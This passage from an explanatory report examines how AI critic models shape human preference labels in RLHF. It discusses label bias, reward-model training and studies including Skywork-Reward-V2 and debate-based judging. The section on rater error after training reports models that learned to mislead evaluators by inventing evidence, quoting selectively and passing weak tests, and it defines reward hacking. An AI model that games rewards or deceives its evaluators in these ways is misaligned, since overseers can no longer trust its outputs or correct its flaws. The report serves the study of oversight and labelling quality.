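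Preference labels on close comparisons can be nearly as noisy. If 53 out of 100 raters prefer the more fluent of two otherwise equal summaries, a model that has to name one winner will choose the fluent summary every time. Raters who see its verdicts could then learn a much stronger preference for fluency than the pool started with. In the experiment with faces, the original group leaned towards "more sad" by three points, while those who worked with the classifier leaned that way by about six. Showing critiques without verdicts would avoid this problem, although the critic's choice of topics might still favour fluency.

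Calibrating raters is hardest to justify when the developer wants to measure how they differ. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which raters had wide discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and often disagreed. They argue that such judgments resemble survey answers more than measurements of a fixed inner preference. If so, coaching raters between judgments would make their labels partly a measure of the coaching.

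Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer a readable summary to a more complete one, and the instructions allow either choice. After some months of using a critic that mostly comments on readability, 80 prefer the readable one. The Bradley-Terry score gap fitted to their labels grows from 0.41 to 1.39. The developer would see a stronger and more consistent preference, even if no critique had told the raters a new fact about these summaries. If the next critic model learned from these raters' critiques, it would probably comment on readability even more.

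A developer can openly train raters to look for errors and follow stated priorities, using written criteria and worked examples. For comparisons that depend on taste, the developer could instead use raters who have never worked with the critic, or at least have some of them label the same pairs as the experienced raters, without help. If the two groups disagreed, the developer would know that the experienced raters' preferences could no longer represent everyone else's, though the critic might not be the cause. Experienced raters have also had more practice, and the people who stay in the job may differ from those who leave.

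## What happens when a model is trained on assisted labels?

A critic model that pushes thousands of raters' choices in the same direction can change how the trained model writes. Simple arithmetic shows how this could help or harm, but there is very little direct evidence. A search found no experiment comparing a model trained on labels from raters who saw AI-written critiques with one trained on labels from raters who did not.

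### How a tilt differs from noise

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B when they work alone. A reward model trained only on this pair learns to score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If 10% of the labels are random errors, such as clicks on the wrong button, the share choosing A falls to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%. The score gap shrinks to 0.32, but A still scores higher. If instead a critique persuades some raters to switch and only 45% choose A, the gap becomes −0.20 and B scores higher.

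Random errors can't reverse the order unless they affect more than half of the labels. If a share p of raters would choose A, and a fraction e of the labels are random errors, the recorded share choosing A is:

0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

Collecting more labels makes the order of the two responses reliable, but it doesn't bring the gap back to 0.41. With 100 labels, each with a 58% chance of going to A, B would win a majority about 4% of the time. With 1,000 labels, that would almost never happen.

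Collecting more biased labels makes the developer more certain of the biased result without correcting it. If bias leaves response A with only a 45% chance of winning each label, A still wins a majority of 100 labels about 13% of the time by luck. With 1,000 labels, that happens less than once in 1,000 attempts.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a small score gap into a large difference in behaviour. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If the original model was equally likely to write A or B, the ideal result of this training is a model that writes A instead of B with probability:

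1 / (1 + exp(−gap / β))

Here β is the strength of the penalty. The table uses a β of 0.1.

| Labels | Raters choosing A | Score gap | Trained model writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without errors or critiques | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| With 10% random errors | 58% | 0.32 | 96% |
| With a critique that favours B | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

Real training doesn't reach this ideal exactly, but it pushes the model in the same direction. Random errors in the labels have little effect on the final model, but the bias toward B makes it write mostly B.

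A consistent bias can be damaging even if it changes few labels. Suppose raters don't care about headings, so the response with headings wins half of all comparisons. If 10 labels in every 100 flip at random, it still wins half. If a critic model's comments about missing headings flip 10 labels in every 100, all towards the response with headings, that response wins 60% of the time. The reward model then learns a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of headings, whatever the subject.

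The arithmetic doesn't show whether a tilt is good or bad. If A is the insulation summary that omits the warning on page 71, the fall from 60% to 45% is what the developer wanted.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, training on 12 million extra unchecked preference pairs did not improve the starting reward model, while adding checked pairs kept improving it. Consistent errors in the unchecked pairs may be part of the explanation, since random errors should matter less as the data grows. The extra pairs may also have contained little new information.

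The researchers then took pairs that had failed their checks, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and added them to the training data. The average benchmark score of their 8-billion-parameter reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that the original labels were wrong more often than right, since reversing them should not have helped otherwise. The researchers did not examine these pairs further, so they don't know what had gone wrong with the labels.

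### Which flaws the model stops making

Training on assisted labels could help by penalising flaws that raters used to miss. In OpenAI's 2022 flaw-finding experiment, critiques raised the share of raters who found a planted flaw from 27% to 45%.

If everyone who misses the flaw prefers the flawed summary because it reads better, the share choosing it falls from 73% to 55% when raters see critiques. Its lead in the reward model shrinks from 0.99 to 0.20, so training still favours it. If raters who miss the flaw choose at random instead, the accurate summary leads with or without critiques, and critiques increase its lead from 0.55 to 0.97. Critiques help under both assumptions, but under the first, training discourages the flaw only if more than half of the raters find it.

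A model trained on assisted labels may learn to avoid the flaws the critic model detects but keep the ones it misses. Suppose a model's responses contain 100 flaws, and the critic detects 70 of them. If training removes 80% of the kinds of flaws the critic detects and none of the others, the total falls from 100 to 44. The critic now detects only 14 of those 44, so its detection rate has dropped from 70% to 32%, even though the critic hasn't changed. A developer who measured progress with the same critic would report an 80% fall in flaws, when the true fall was 56%.

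The overlooked flaws could even become more common if they make a response more attractive in other ways. For example, a summary that leaves out complications is shorter and easier to read.

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it acknowledged that it had focused on errors that someone can point out in one place, while real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer. Training on labels from raters who used such a critic would probably discourage a wrong figure in one sentence more than an argument that gradually overstates its evidence.

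This problem is likely to be worse if the critic and the trained model tend to miss the same things. Developers often build both from the same original model, so they have learned from much the same data. If neither model connects a mild winter with lower heating bills, the summary will leave out page 71 and the critic won't point out the omission.

The nearest evidence comes from AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged whether a stronger model's answers to programming problems and logic puzzles were correct. The stronger model also critiqued its own answers. It solved 60% to 74% of the problems and was right 76% to 91% of the time when checking answers, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes.

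In three of the five pairs of models tested, the critic cut the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, compared with giving the judge only a defence of the answer. But when the critic was wrong, it had usually approved a bad answer rather than invented an objection to a good one. The judges that benefited from critiques were about as accurate as the critic, so they probably missed many of the same errors. The experiment can't show whether a critic from a different developer would have caught those errors, because some may have been hard for any model to find.

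In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and adding it did not help. The judges also checked answers themselves less often when they had a critique to read. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, one judge had checked the answer itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic and in 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues note an earlier finding that larger models are better critics but write responses that are harder to criticise. A developer who upgrades both the critic and the model that writes the responses therefore can't assume that the critic will catch a larger share of the flaws.

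The researchers consider approving a wrong answer more harmful in training than rejecting a right one, because approval rewards flawed reasoning while rejection only withholds a reward. This distinction mostly disappears with preference labels, because when a rater picks the worse of two responses, the label rewards that response and penalises the better one.

Training the critic alongside the model could reduce the harm or add to it. If the critic is rewarded for each real flaw it finds, it should adapt as the model's flaws change. If it is rewarded when raters like its critiques, it may learn to make complaints that are easy to accept, and the model will only have to avoid drawing those complaints.

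### Rater error after training without critiques

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a model's errors harder for people to notice. They trained models to answer questions about long stories or to write programs. Human evaluators judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After training, the evaluators approved more wrong outputs, and their overall error rate rose.

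| Task and source of reward | Rater error before training | Rater error after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on human judgments of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on preference labels from chatbot users | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

These figures measure how accurately people judged correctness, not what they preferred. Only the second experiment used ordinary preference labels. In the first, the labels came from people who had judged arguments written by other people or by GPT-4. The third used no labels, because the two tests stood in for the way people usually check a program.

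People didn't see AI-written critiques in any of the experiments, so we don't know whether critiques would have reduced the increase. The models' errors suggest that critiques would have helped in some cases. The trained models sometimes invented evidence to support a wrong answer. If a critique said that a quotation wasn't in the story, a rater who had the story could quickly check. The models also quoted real passages selectively, which is harder to catch because a critic would have to find what they had left out. Some wrong programs passed every test that raters wrote, but a critic could suggest an input that makes the program fail, and the rater could run it.

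If raters saw critiques only after training, the model would not have learned to hide its errors from that critic. If they had also seen critiques during training, it would have discouraged the errors those critiques named. In the programming experiment, raters often looked first for code that would fail on unusual inputs, and the trained model made fewer of these easily spotted errors. But the model learned this from the two tests, not from raters, so the experiment only suggests what training on assisted labels might do.

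When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' wrong answers misled people much less often. This supports giving labelers assistance, as long as it makes their labels more accurate.

Other researchers dispute how much the study shows about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the stories. The models being trained saw only the beginning of each story. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of these shortened texts lacked enough information to answer the question. The models therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it is not surprising that they learned to give convincing answers instead.

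Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment that used preference labels from chatbot users. They used a newer model, showed the full stories to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy had not improved in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Shortened stories alone therefore don't explain the original result.

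They did not rerun the other two experiments or have people judge the answers again. In the programming experiment, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but think the study probably exaggerates the effect.

A second version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers, who stand by their claim. They argue that shortened texts are common in practice, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long source. Many raters do lack that time, but this does not explain why the model had to answer without the relevant part of the story.

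The dispute also shows that a reward model needs the source document to learn correctly from assisted labels. Suppose a critique points raters to page 71 of the insulation report, and most of them choose summary B. The critique has made the label more accurate, but a reward model given only the two summaries can't learn that A left something out. It may instead learn to score summaries higher when they mention uncertainty, and the model trained with it may then add caveats that have no basis in the source.

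### The nearest comparisons of trained models

*Skywork-Reward-V2* includes the closest comparison that used human raters. The same raters checked three similar sets of existing preference pairs, with different help for each set. The researchers then trained reward models on the results and tested them on benchmarks that included both human preferences and comparisons with a known correct choice.

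| What raters could use | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, with AI-written notes on how to judge the pair | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The AI-written notes described the task, listed the qualities a good response should have, and gave a guideline for choosing between the two responses. The score was 0.7 points higher with the notes, but reward models trained on the three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before the raters checked the pairs, so the notes may have made no difference.

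The full protocol's gain of 2.8 points over showing raters only the responses is more convincing. But raters also searched the web and had AI assistants run code, so the gain doesn't show that AI-written critiques improve a reward model. The researchers classed about three quarters of the pairs in the wider dataset as objective, so the gain may come mainly from better fact-checking. The scores also measure the reward models, not the responses of a model trained with them.

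Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who used lessons instead of AI critiques, trained an algorithm on the choices people made in the delivery game. When people had learned to choose by regret, the points a path gives up, the algorithm learned near-optimal driving more often than it did from untrained people's choices. It performed comparatively poorly when people had learned to choose by partial return, so labels that follow a standard more consistently don't always produce a better model.

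*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models with and without critiques, but used an AI judge instead of human raters. Reward hacking means learning to earn a high reward without doing the task well. The judge saw either an answer alone, an answer with a second model's response, or both followed by the first model's reply. The researchers deliberately weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its output to fewer than 50 words.

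During training, the weakened judge's verdicts stayed closest to the correct answers when it saw all three turns and drifted furthest when it saw only the answer. The trained models' accuracy followed the same order. With a stronger judge, the reply added no further benefit. This suggests that critiques can improve the trained model as well as the labels, at least when the judge couldn't have solved the problem alone. But the researchers call the benefit of extra turns tentative, and they used tasks with correct answers. The result also doesn't show whether human raters would check critiques as reliably during months of labelling.

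### How developers use critics now

Developers' own documents describe critics that assist raters, models that replace raters, and reward models that learn from written critiques.

On 27 June 2024, OpenAI announced that it was "beginning the work to integrate" models like CriticGPT into its RLHF labelling and planned to expand the work. This shows what the company intended at the time, but not how it collects labels today.

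The Skywork project's 2025 protocol let raters use search engines and chatbots under set rules. Raters had to search the web when a comparison required fact-checking, and for code they had an AI model run the program. The protocol prohibited relying completely on AI models and made the rater responsible for the final choice.

AI models then labelled many more pairs, using similar pairs with human labels as examples. Whenever the reward model disagreed with a human label, the system selected up to eight similar pairs for the AI models to label. So if an assistant had biased the human labels, the bias could have spread to many pairs that no rater saw. Later, the AI models and reward models selected millions more pairs without human involvement.

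The Skywork researchers found that human judgment still mattered. In one test, filtering the data with AI models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Their raters followed criteria prepared for each pair, which made the labels more consistent, but the researchers acknowledge that this may have excluded some minority preferences.

Other developers have replaced human labels with AI labels for some kinds of judgment. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the first project to use reinforcement learning from AI feedback combined AI labels for harmlessness with human labels for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on AI labels alone. In both projects, no rater could reject a bad AI judgment before it became a label.

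Written critiques can also become training data. An ordinary preference label records which response won, but not why. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba trained reward models that write a critique before choosing a response. A model received one point for a right choice and none for a wrong one. It received a bonus if its choice was right and its critique made largely the same main points as a person's critique of the same pair.

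In tests on new pairs, models trained this way chose correctly more often than models trained only on the choices. The researchers then trained another model to predict the bonus for pairs without human critiques, and the results were about as good. Human critiques mattered because AI models were poor at judging critiques without them. On 49 examples the researchers had checked, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when it judged a critique directly, but 86% when it compared the critique's main points with a person's.

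This method could help with the insulation summaries, because the reward model would learn that B won for including the caveat and not for its plain style. But the human critique is the standard, so the model gets no bonus for identifying a real flaw that the person missed. If people wrote those critiques with an AI assistant's help, the reward model would also learn which faults the assistant tends to mention. Raters in OpenAI's 2022 experiment left most of the AI critiques they adopted unedited, so a collection of "human" critiques could consist largely of text written by a critic model.
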